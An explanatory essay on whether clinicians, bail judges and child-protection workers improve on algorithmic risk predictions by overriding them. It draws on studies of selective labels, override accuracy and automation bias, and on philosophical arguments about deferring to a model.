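An X-ray study shows why the class matters. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms that other researchers had tested in 2021. The task was to spot a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays, and the majority view of five other radiologists counted as the truth. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 cases, but the published percentages imply that 42 of those patients did not have one. One radiologist correctly cleared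 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106 real cases, and so got one more case right than the algorithms did. Another correctly cleared 20 but missed 29, and so got nine fewer right.

The radiologists had some ability to tell apart patients whom the algorithms had grouped together, but simply letting them decide would have been a mistake. They were looking at the same images as the algorithms, so they had no extra information in the ordinary sense, and a better algorithm might have found what they found. In a 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues trained five image models to predict the results of two blood tests for heart trouble, and compared the models with radiologists' written reports. Each model added information to the reports, and the reports added information to each model. This comparison measures what an ideal reasoner could gain by combining the two, and real doctors may gain less.

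### When the decision determines the outcome

All these tests require data on patients' outcomes, which the doctor's decision can affect. A decision such as admission can also determine which outcomes anyone later observes, a problem called selective labels. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

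Suppose two bleeding patients have the same model inputs, and both would recover without treatment. A doctor admits one of them more or less at random. A specialist then decides to treat the bleed, which the study counts as a bad outcome. The other patient recovers at home, which counts as a good one. In the test, the doctor would appear to have told the two patients apart, even though neither needed treatment.

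Alur and colleagues argue that their study largely avoids this because the emergency doctor decides on admission while a specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because the study also counts discharged patients who come back within 30 days. Both points help, but specialists can only order urgent procedures for patients who are in the hospital, and some patients sent home may have recovered from bleeding that would have prompted a procedure if they had been admitted. The count of 42 to 2 therefore probably overstates what the doctors knew, by an unknown amount. Differences between the three hospitals could also have inflated it. If one hospital had sicker patients and admitted more of them, admission would be correlated with bad outcomes even if the doctors at each hospital couldn't tell which of their patients were at higher risk.

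The opposite error is also possible. If admission leads to treatment that works, the admitted patients do well and the doctors' worry looks unfounded. The bleeding study reduces this risk by counting the urgent procedure as a bad outcome. In other settings, the treatment decision can make a prediction come true. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers people in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. If doctors expect a patient never to wake up and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the doctors' forecast appears correct. Comparing forecasts with deaths would therefore make their judgement look excellent even if they had been guessing.

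Selective labels can also corrupt the model that the clinician is being compared with. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. Doctors can confirm such a blockage only by threading a catheter into the arteries, and they do this for few patients. The researchers trained three models on patients from one emergency department who had the procedure. Among such patients, the models were fairly good at predicting who would need a stent or bypass, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770. But when the models were used to predict a serious heart event or death within 30 days in 65,854 visits where nobody had ordered a catheter or a stress test, their AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 is worse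 than chance, so the patients whom the models rated as safer tended to be in more danger.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 50 of them have a blockage that the ECG does not show. Doctors notice the symptoms and test 45 of the 50, along with 45 of the other 950. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them have a blockage. Doctors test 900 of the 1,000, largely regardless of symptoms, and find 270 blockages.

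| Tracing | Blockage among tested patients | Blockage among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 910 (0.5%) |
| Abnormal | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on the tested patients will predict a higher risk for a normal tracing than for an abnormal one. This pattern is real in its data, but it exists because doctors had a good reason to test those particular people, so the model's predictions are badly wrong for everyone else.

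The real comparison is less clean because the researchers used different outcomes for tested and untested patients, and heart events have many causes. But they also trained models on data from a Chinese hospital to recognise particular kinds of blockage. Among the untested American patients, a model for complete blockages, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of only 0.310. The doctors' choice of whom to test could explain this gap more easily than the difference in outcomes could. A clinician who doubts a model's estimate should therefore ask whether the model was trained on patients like hers or only on those whom doctors had already chosen to test.

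Statistical corrections cannot fully solve the problem. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues found that reweighting the tested patients by their recorded inputs did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting worked only when they used each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended on information the model lacked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the related point that if the decision-maker sees more than the records contain, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. Suppose the hospital had lost track of the 50 discharged patients in the earlier example. Anywhere from none to all of them could have done badly, so the rate for the whole group could be anything from 16% to 66%. To get a single figure, researchers typically assume that patients with the same records would have fared the same on average whether or not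 the doctor selected them, which rules out the unseen information they are trying to detect.

Researchers can model the unrecorded information instead. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) does this for decisions to admit patients to hospital and then to intensive care. It estimates that women needed a 5.1% risk of death to get an intensive care bed, while men needed a 4.5% risk. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how the unrecorded information influences decisions and outcomes, and researchers can only partly test those assumptions with the data.

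### Is a decision a prediction?

Admissions reflect more than a doctor's forecast of how a patient will do. A doctor may admit a low-risk patient who lives alone or whom no clinic can see that week. Such reasons usually add noise that makes doctors' knowledge harder to detect, so a negative result would not show that they know nothing beyond what the model captures.

Averaging results across doctors who differ in how cautious they are can also make them look less skilled than any of them is. Suppose one doctor catches 50% of bad outcomes and raises false alarms for 10% of the other patients, while a more cautious colleague catches 90% and raises false alarms for 50%. Suppose also that a model can match either doctor at the right cut-off, and that it catches 80% with a false-alarm rate of 30%. On average, the doctors catch 70% with a false-alarm rate of 30%, so the model appears to beat them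 even though it has no advantage over either one.

In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) avoid this by comparing the algorithm with one doctor at a time. They used records from a free Chinese programme of pre-pregnancy health checks, covering couples with births in 2014 and 2015. Doctors had marked each couple as normal or high-risk. The researchers concentrated on 584 doctors who had each assessed more than 300 couples, and trained the algorithm on part of these doctors' records.

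Among couples left out of the program's training data, the doctors had flagged 22.6% of those who went on to have an abnormal birth and 20.7% of the others, which is barely better than chance. The program was not especially good either (AUC 0.69). For each doctor, the researchers tested whether the program, at some cut-off, would catch more abnormal births with fewer false alarms than the doctor, and they replaced the doctor only if the evidence for this was strong. A test based on conventional confidence regions replaced 175 doctors (30%). A Bayesian version, which calculates the probability that the program is better, replaced 269 (46.1%). With those 269 replaced, the combined system caught 33.2% of abnormal births and raised false alarms for 18.6% of other couples.

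The test has a different purpose from the one about bleeding patients. Feng and colleagues test whether the program makes better decisions than a given doctor, while Alur and colleagues test whether doctors have any information that the algorithm lacks. The doctor who reduced everything to good and bad signs could make worse decisions than the program and still have information it lacks. Replacing her with the program would improve the predictions but lose that information.

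In the pregnancy data, there was little sign that doctors had such knowledge. The researchers could not find a combination of doctors and program that beat the program alone, and replacing doctors only in the cases where they seemed likely to err did no better than replacing them altogether. In a simulation where 750 of 2,000 doctors made proper use of private information, the combination did beat the program. The results may differ from those of the bleeding study because the pregnancy program had 168 inputs, including test results, medical history and lifestyle, which left doctors less to add than a nine-item score would.

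But these records may make the doctors look less accurate than they were. The doctors saw couples before conception, when there was still time to act. If a doctor found a problem and treated it successfully, the couple had a normal birth and the study counted the warning as a false alarm. Couples who decided against pregnancy because of a warning would not appear in the data, since the study included only couples with a recorded pregnancy outcome.

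The number of doctors who keep their jobs in this exercise also depends heavily on whether the doctor or the program must be shown to be better. A doctor with few recorded cases is hard to tell apart from the program, so she stays, while an equally poor doctor with a long record loses her job. When the researchers instead kept only doctors who were clearly better than the program, six or seven of the 584 remained. For about 308 doctors, more than half, the records were too thin or the difference too small to show which was better.

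## Do clinicians' overrides improve on the model?

Clinicians who see a model's risk estimate can correct its mistakes or be misled by them. Neither was possible for the Chinese doctors who assessed couples before pregnancy, because they never saw the program's predictions. To learn whether overrides help, one has to compare how clinicians did in the cases where they departed from the model with how they would have done by following it. Published figures on overrides often don't include that comparison.

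### When both have the same facts

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when clinicians disagree with a model but have no information it lacks. In the experiment, 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul diagnosed 100 still images of eardrums, choosing between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again, this time with the answers a program had given from those images.

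In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the program's. On the second reading, clinicians accepted the program's answer in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104, an override rate of 21%. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the accepted cases and 31.7% of the rejected ones.

A clinician who accepts the program's answer is right exactly when the program is, so the first percentage measures the program's accuracy in the accepted cases. The second should be compared with the program's accuracy in the same 104 cases. Since the program got 95 of the 100 images right, the published counts imply that it was right in between 55 and 69 of the 104, while the clinicians were right in 33. Overriding therefore led to between 22 and 36 fewer correct diagnoses than accepting the program's answers would have.

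Yet the clinicians had a real sense of when to doubt the program. It was wrong in 4% of the answers they accepted and in at least a third of those they rejected. In the terms used earlier for bedside findings, a rejection had a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 for an error by the program. But even when a clinician had disagreed with it, the program was so seldom wrong that the ratio had to be about 7 to 9 to make an error as likely as not. The clinicians therefore rejected its answers too often.

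Junior residents, senior residents and professors would all have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the program gave. Junior residents were right in 8 of their 48 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30, and professors in 11 of 26. The professors' extra experience did not make their overrides more accurate than the senior residents', though these numbers are small. The professors also rejected the program's answer most often. With the program's help, junior residents were 86.6% accurate, senior residents 93.8%, and professors 89.7%.

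The experiment probably makes the program look better than it is. Two ear specialists decided the correct answers by examining images, and the researchers excluded every image on which the two disagreed. A professor's doubts may have been most valuable on those images. The clinicians also typically spent three seconds on an image, much less than a careful second look would take.

Doctors who predict readmission after an organ transplant have made a similar mistake. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues surveyed 38 clinicians, who made 125 assessments of 83 patients using exactly the facts the model had. The clinicians then saw the model's estimate and could revise their own. On average they moved about a third of the way towards it, and their AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.61, compared with 0.84 for the model on its test patients. Transplant specialists moved about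 halfway and reached 0.88, while endocrinologists moved a quarter of the way and stayed close to chance. By keeping most of their first guess, the clinicians partly overrode the model, although they had no extra facts to justify doing so.

In the main result of Dean and colleagues, human predictions alone had an AUC of 0.57, the model 0.84, and a combination of the two 0.86. The combination's higher AUC does not show that clinicians contributed information the model lacked, because the "human" predictions came from a formula. The researchers had fitted it to the 125 survey answers to estimate what a clinician would have said about all 1,537 transplants. The formula used age, body mass index, blood sugar and other facts that the model already had. It may have summarised them helpfully, but it could not have contained anything that a doctor had noticed at the bedside.

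### When clinicians knew more

Primary-care clinicians often know a good deal about their patients that a risk model leaves out. In the second half of 2018, clinics at Oregon Health & Science University showed clinicians a commercial score from 0 to 4 for each patient's risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission within a year. Clinicians could raise or lower the score by one point. The score used little beyond insurance, relationship status, recent hospital use and twelve diagnoses. Clinicians could also consider how severe a disease was, whether the patient took their medicines and whether anyone helped at home. They changed 14.3% of 47,940 scores, lowering slightly more than they raised.

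When the university's researchers followed the patients through 2019, the adjusted scores ranked their risk of emergency visits, admissions and death more accurately than the original scores did. All three improvements were statistically significant overall, but the improvement was not significant among Black patients, who made up only 3% of the group.

The outcomes of the patients whose scores clinicians changed could not have shown this on their own. Of the patients whose scores were lowered, 74% had none of the three bad outcomes and 26% had at least one, compared with at most 22% of all patients. But the patients with lowered scores had presumably started with high ones, so a clinician could be right to lower a score even though the patient was still riskier than average.

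Some of the information the clinicians added was already in the record. They were more likely to raise the scores of patients with long medication lists, poorly controlled diabetes or signs of depression, and a better model could have used all of these. Some changes also weren't forecasts, because clinicians told interviewers that they occasionally raised a score to get a patient extra help, regardless of the patient's risk. If that help kept the patient out of hospital, the raised score would look like a mistake.

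Hospital clinicians may accept a model's estimate but refuse the treatment recommended because of it. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital in Nashville between November 2020 and January 2022. Each day, a model estimated every child's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. In a randomly chosen half of 17,427 hospital stays, a blood specialist reviewed children whose estimated risk reached 2.5% and could advise the treating team to start a blood thinner.

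The specialists set aside 203 of the 490 cases they reviewed because the child was very premature, about to have major surgery, likely to bleed or due to go home, or had poor kidney function. They recommended treatment for the other 287. The treating teams declined 213 of those recommendations, or 74%. The teams did not see the model's probability, so they were rejecting a colleague's recommendation.

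Clots occurred in 0.9% of stays in the intervention group and 0.7% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Walker and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to the refusals, which is plausible because the share of children who received preventive drugs rose only from 1.8% to 2.7%. But this does not show that the refusals harmed anyone. Clots developed in 9 of the 213 children whose teams declined (4.2%), 7 of the 74 whose teams agreed (9.5%), and 50 of the 932 high-risk children in the control group (5.4%). After adjustment for predicted risk, clot rates did not clearly differ between the groups.

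These figures don't show that the teams were right either, because the teams may have accepted the advice for the sickest children. The trial randomised children to the review, not to the drug, so nobody knows what the drug would have done for the 213. Some teams refused because of information the model did not have. A team might know that a child was about to go home, or that staff would remove a central line, a catheter that can cause clots, within a day. Other teams feared bleeding, which is a concern about the action threshold. Three of the 74 treated children had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding, but with so few children the true rate of major bleeding could be as high as 4%.

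Cancer doctors have also given reasons for disagreeing with a model. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, software searched imaging reports for signs that a patient's cancer was growing and that treatment was likely to change, then emailed the oncologist a list of suitable clinical trials. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that when oncologists were asked whether it was reasonable to consider a new treatment, they said no in 44 of 254 replies, or 17%. Only 12% of the emails got a reply, so the rate among all patients could be quite different.

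The researchers read the charts and found that in 27 of the 44 cases the scans showed a mixed response, or growth that was slow or doubtful. Three patients seemed too ill for new treatment, and only one case was a clear error by the software. So most of these oncologists probably had no decisive fact that the software lacked. The software had processed reports of the same scans, and the oncologists wanted stronger evidence of growth before changing a treatment. It is hard to judge whether they were right, because an oncologist who thinks a change unreasonable will usually not make one, which itself makes the prediction fail.

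The same trial tested a human check before the emails went out. For half of the patients in the intervention group, a research assistant read the chart first and withheld 269 of 1,158 emails. Only 46 of those were withheld because the software had raised a false alarm. Most of the other patients had a condition that rules people out of trials, such as uncontrolled tumours in the brain. The check had no measurable benefit. Oncologists agreed with 81% of the checked emails they answered and 84% of the unchecked ones, and the check did not change how many patients joined a trial.

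None of these studies involved sepsis or a patient deteriorating on a ward, and none could show, for each override, whether the clinician or the model was right about a patient the clinician had examined. Research in the courts has come closer to showing this.

### Bail judges

In many American courts, a formula estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and a judge decides whether to follow its recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 such cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

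A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the formula's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers compared the defendants each judge released with the same number of defendants the formula scored lowest. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have included only 12 such people, she has chosen worse than the formula. If she differed from the formula only in being more lenient, she would have released the same 80 people and the two numbers would match.

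The comparison requires the outcomes of defendants whom the formula would have released but the judge detained, which is the selective labels problem again. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released far more people than others. This let the researchers see how misconduct changed as judges released a larger share of similar defendants, and extend the trend to the point where everyone was released. Without the random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about detained defendants, and the share of judges who did worse than the formula could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

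When judges overrode a risk formula in deciding whom to release, 90% of them did worse than the formula and 10% did better. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The good judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the formula about as often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar inputs. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues built a second program that imitated the judges' decisions from the formula's inputs alone. The good judges did better than the program's imitation of them, so whatever they added to those inputs was useful. What the poor judges added was mostly noise, since they did worse than their imitation.

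All the judges had a written report with details the formula ignored, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. The poor judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's concerns, which predict more. After hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the poor judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

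A clinician shaken by a recent missed case might react as the judges who performed poorly did, but courts differ from hospitals in ways that limit the comparison. These judges had one lawful aim, while a doctor must also consider what a treatment will do and what the patient wants. The judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore a good test of how people use extra facts on paper, but it shows little about what they learn from meeting someone.

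### Child-protection workers

Staff who answer child-protection calls have done better. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, to help them decide which families to investigate. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was highest, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs to the model, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some scores were wrong.

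De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, recalculating what each score should have been and checking how workers had responded to the wrong ones. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags, and 43% of those that should not have appeared. They were even better at noticing danger that the score did not reflect. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate no matter how low the displayed score was.

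Unlike the faulty calculation, the workers could draw on what the caller said and on the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. The records made this an easier test than most clinicians face, because the workers could look up much of what they needed. A "wrong" score here also means one that differed from the model's intended output, which may itself have predicted the child's outcome poorly. De-Arteaga and colleagues did find that, among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the same agency made those decisions and may have relied on the same records.

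In a later trial, *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised reports about 4,681 children in one US county, so that teams of social workers could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams had not simply shifted their investigations to children with high scores.

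The score came from past records, while the teams also had the details of the new report. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have changed how they used those details. When they had a score, they were more likely to write about what was new and what was old in a family's situation. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation. They also suggest that the teams looked for children whom an investigation would help, who are not always the children at highest risk.

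Workers with the score probably did better than the agency would have done by just investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, even under assumptions that favored the score. The law did not allow the trial to test that policy, so the researchers estimated a best case for it. They assumed that children whom workers investigated despite scores below the cutoff would have been no worse off without the visit. For children with scores above the cutoff whom workers did not investigate, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

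A second trial suggests that following the score can also help. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The supervisors could still make their own decisions, but the gain coincided with more attention to high scores.

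### Failing to override

Studies that count only overrides miss the cases in which a clinician should have overridden the model and didn't. One cause of these failures is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence indicates it is wrong. It can lead a clinician to give an unnecessary treatment because of a false alert, or to overlook a sick patient because no alert appeared.

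The eardrum experiment contains some evidence that a program's wrong answer can lead clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis. The clinician's first diagnosis was right and the program's was wrong in 32 to 46 readings. In 13 of these, the clinician gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the program's answer, a rate of at least 28%. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because people do not always read an image the same way twice. But when the program agreed with a correct first diagnosis, only about 4% of the second diagnoses were wrong. The comparison is imperfect, since images that the program misreads may also be harder for people. Some of the professors' errors fit the same pattern. They first correctly read certain eardrums as having neither a perforation nor fluid, then reported one or the other after seeing the program's answer.

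In the same experiment, when clinicians initially disagreed with the program, they went on to accept 16 of its wrong answers and reject 55 to 69 of its right ones. Unnecessary overrides were thus at least three times as common as missed ones. A less accurate program would give more wrong answers, so the balance could easily reverse.

Experiments outside medicine show that a score can influence people's judgement even when it carries no better information. When researchers altered an algorithm's prediction of whether someone would reoffend, participants' predictions moved towards the altered score. In other experiments with risk assessments, participants almost always relied on the assessments to the same extent whether or not the assessments were performing well. People who cannot tell a good score from a bad one will override good scores too often and bad scores too rarely.

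An explicit recommendation may add its own pressure. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. For borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences people expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on a formula's advice may expect less blame if it goes badly. A nurse who withholds treatment against a protocol may expect more blame, so she could follow an alert she believes is wrong, and better judgement alone would not prevent that failure to override.

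Hospitals will notice mistaken overrides more easily than missed ones, because an override usually leaves a trace, such as a dismissed alert or a refused order. When a clinician follows a wrong estimate, the record shows only that the clinician and the model agreed.

### Reading an override rate

The studies differ too much to compare their override rates strictly, but they show no sign that a high or low rate is associated with good results.

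| Setting | Override rate | What people knew that the model lacked | Overrides compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care risk scores | 14% | Home life, self-care, severity of disease | Ranked patients better |
| Notices of cancer progression | 17% of replies | In a few cases, how ill the patient was | Unknown |
| Bail recommendations | 18% | Details in a written report | Worse for 90% of judges, better for 10% |
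| Eardrum images | 21% of disagreements | Nothing | Worse |
| Mandatory child-protection flags | 34% | The call and the correct records | More common when the flag was wrong |
| Clot prevention in children | 74% | Plans for discharge or removing a catheter | No clear difference |

People seem to have done best when they had relevant facts that the model lacked and the model was weak without them. The primary-care score was crude, and the faulty child-protection score was missing whole family histories. The eardrum program was accurate and used the same image as the clinicians, so they had little to correct. But having more information than the model was not enough, since every bail judge had the extra report and most used it badly. A clinician with information the model lacks still has to judge whether it predicts the outcome and how strongly, and the judges who used the report badly went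 wrong at that step.

An override rate doesn't measure whether clinicians' overrides improve on the model. Suppose that two hospitals each override 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, a rate of 20%. If clinicians at the first hospital are right in 130 of those 200 cases, they make 60 more correct predictions than the model would have, while if those at the second are right in 70, they make 60 fewer.

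A change in the override rate also may not show whether decisions have improved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain, and returned to their earlier behaviour afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often had not improved the judges' decisions.

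Override rates also depend on the resources available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examined homeless services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers had to infer the standard rule from past assignments. Departures from that rule shifted towards whichever service had newly free places, and were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules might explain the calendar pattern. In a hospital, the number of free intensive care beds could affect overrides in the same way, however good the clinicians' judgement is.

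Pokharel and colleagues also prove that even a perfect decision-maker's override rate may be unrelated to how much good the overrides do. Suppose a caseworker can override only once in two days. Each day there is a 50% chance that an override would achieve nothing, a 25% chance that it would do 2 units of good and a 25% chance that it would do 10. If she saves her override for the second day, she can expect to gain 3 units, so she should use it on the first day only for a gain of 10, which is available 25% of the time. If every gain were 100 times as large, waiting would be worth 300 units and she should still override on the first day only 25% of the time, although each override would do 100 times as much good.

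## What makes an override justified at the moment it is made?

Researchers judge overrides by their results, but a clinician has to decide before any results exist. Whether she is justified depends on what she knows at the time and what she could easily find out. Suppose patients with certain symptoms and signs have a 16% risk of sepsis, and the threshold for giving antibiotics is 10%. A clinician who treats 100 of these patients is right to treat all of them, although about 84 will not have sepsis. A clinician who prescribes on a whim is not justified just because the blood culture comes back positive.

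A hypothetical 70-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. The hospital's model puts her risk of sepsis at 4%, below the 10% threshold. A nurse with 20 years' experience thinks the patient looks ill but can't say why, and the patient says she doesn't feel right. Philosophers disagree about how much the nurse's impression should count.

### Use all the evidence

The simplest argument for acting on the impression is that it is evidence. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended the principle of total evidence, which tells anyone estimating a probability to use all the relevant evidence they have. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, reconstructs a proof of its value that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The proof compares choosing an action after an observation with choosing one beforehand:

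Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e),

where e stands for each possible observation, a for each possible action, and EU for the expected benefit. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has made the observation can still do what she would have done without it. It is larger whenever some observation would change the best action.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same 4% estimate, 40 have sepsis. The nurse thinks that 100 of the 1,000 look ill, and 16 of those 100 have sepsis. A 10% threshold implies that treating a patient with sepsis does nine times as much good as treating a patient without it does harm. On that scale, treating nobody scores zero, and treating everybody scores 40 × 9 − 960 = −600. Treating only the patients who look ill scores 16 × 9 − 84 = 60. If looking ill were unrelated to sepsis, only four of the 100 would have it. A nurse who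 knew this would treat none of them, and the score would be zero, the same as if the nurse had not looked.

But she may not know how many of the 100 have sepsis. If she believes that 16 do when only four do, treating all 100 gives 4 × 9 − 96 = −60. Schurz assumes that people have estimated the probabilities reliably, and he sets aside evidence whose probabilities are very imprecise. A nurse's unexplained impression is usually evidence of that kind.

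Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, argue against weighing all the evidence, because experts making important predictions would often do better to ignore most of it. One of their examples is the interview effect, in which employers and admissions officers predict less accurately from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, also pointed out that statistical procedures used in practice often leave out data because using all of it would be too unwieldy.

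Applying the principle to the woman on the ward means raising the 4% by the amount the impression justifies and treating her if the result exceeds 10%. The principle does not specify that amount. But Schurz also concludes from the proof that people should gather more evidence when doing so takes little effort, and this advice is easier to follow. The nurse can take the woman's pulse again, examine her abdomen and ask what feels wrong.

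### Defer to the better predictor

Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together usually replaces their own hunch with the pharmacist's answer rather than averaging the two. Philosophers call this pre-emption. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses Arnon Keren's definition, in which an authority's opinion gives people a reason to believe it and also a reason to disregard their other evidence on the question.

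The argument for rarely overriding a risk model is that a clinician who weighs evidence less reliably than the model will make its predictions worse by adjusting them. Bishop and Trout call such adjustments selective defection, and cite experiments like Goldberg's in which people found too many exceptions to a successful rule. In an earlier paper, *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), they recommend overriding a rule "only in very unusual circumstances".

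They blame overconfidence. In one experiment, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Any certainty the nurse feels about her patient is therefore weak evidence. On this view, the team should accept the model's 4% estimate and withhold antibiotics.

Pre-emption makes most sense when the authority has already considered the evidence one sets aside, or could do so if told. A pharmacist can change the answer after learning that the customer has kidney disease. The sepsis model had no information about how the woman looks, so its low estimate doesn't mean her appearance is unimportant. Someone who defers completely would also have to ignore the broken leg in Meehl's example.

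Bishop and Trout avoid that result by accepting that experts can improve on a rule when they have a well-supported theoretical reason to depart from it, particularly if they are relying on a fact the rule doesn't use. Suppose the woman's surgeon knows that the join in her bowel was difficult to make and may be leaking. Unlike the nurse, who has only the impression, the surgeon has both a fact the model doesn't use and a well-understood reason why it raises the risk of sepsis.

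The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch defend a milder version of deference. They hold that doctors should normally adopt the conclusion of a superior AI system, but that practical know-how can sometimes excuse a doctor for not doing so. Pozzi and colleagues object that this ranks clinical know-how below the program from the start. The word "excuse" is also odd because it implies wrongdoing, and a doctor does nothing wrong by acting on a clinical impression if doing so improves decisions.

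### Treat the model as a colleague

The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both have usually been right before, and equally often, so neither has a good reason to prefer her own answer. Each should become less confident and check the sum. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

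Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied the idea to medicine in 2020. In their example, a dermatologist and a program disagree, with about equal confidence, about whether a patient has skin cancer. Grote and Berens think deferring to the program would seem reasonable, since it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they think it is hard to know how much weight to give its answer without knowing how the program produced it.

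This approach is attractive because it treats disagreement as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong, without assuming which. Suppose the nurse puts the woman's risk at 20%. If the team gives the nurse's estimate and the model's equal weight, the average is 12%, and the team would treat. However, the nurse has also seen the woman's chart, so the average counts the facts in it twice.

A deeper problem is that the nurse and the model have different evidence. If a human colleague had suggested 4%, the nurse could have described how the woman looks. The colleague might then have revised the figure, or explained that many patients look like that after bowel surgery. A sepsis score can do neither. A conversational program could take in the nurse's description, but then it would no longer lack that information. The reasons it gave might also differ from what produced its answer. Holm (2023),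 in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports this criticism of software that explains a model's output after the fact.

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel therefore proposed in 2022 that when an AI system contradicts a doctor's diagnosis, a second doctor should give an opinion. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with a program. Pozzi and colleagues reply that waiting for a second doctor can delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor may add a third opinion. Both are real drawbacks, but a second opinion suits the woman's case well because another clinician can look at her, ideally before hearing what the nurse thinks.

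The rule does nothing when the doctor and the program agree, although both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite work that calls this false confirmation. If the woman had looked fine to the nurse, the low score might have reassured the nurse, and nobody would have checked.

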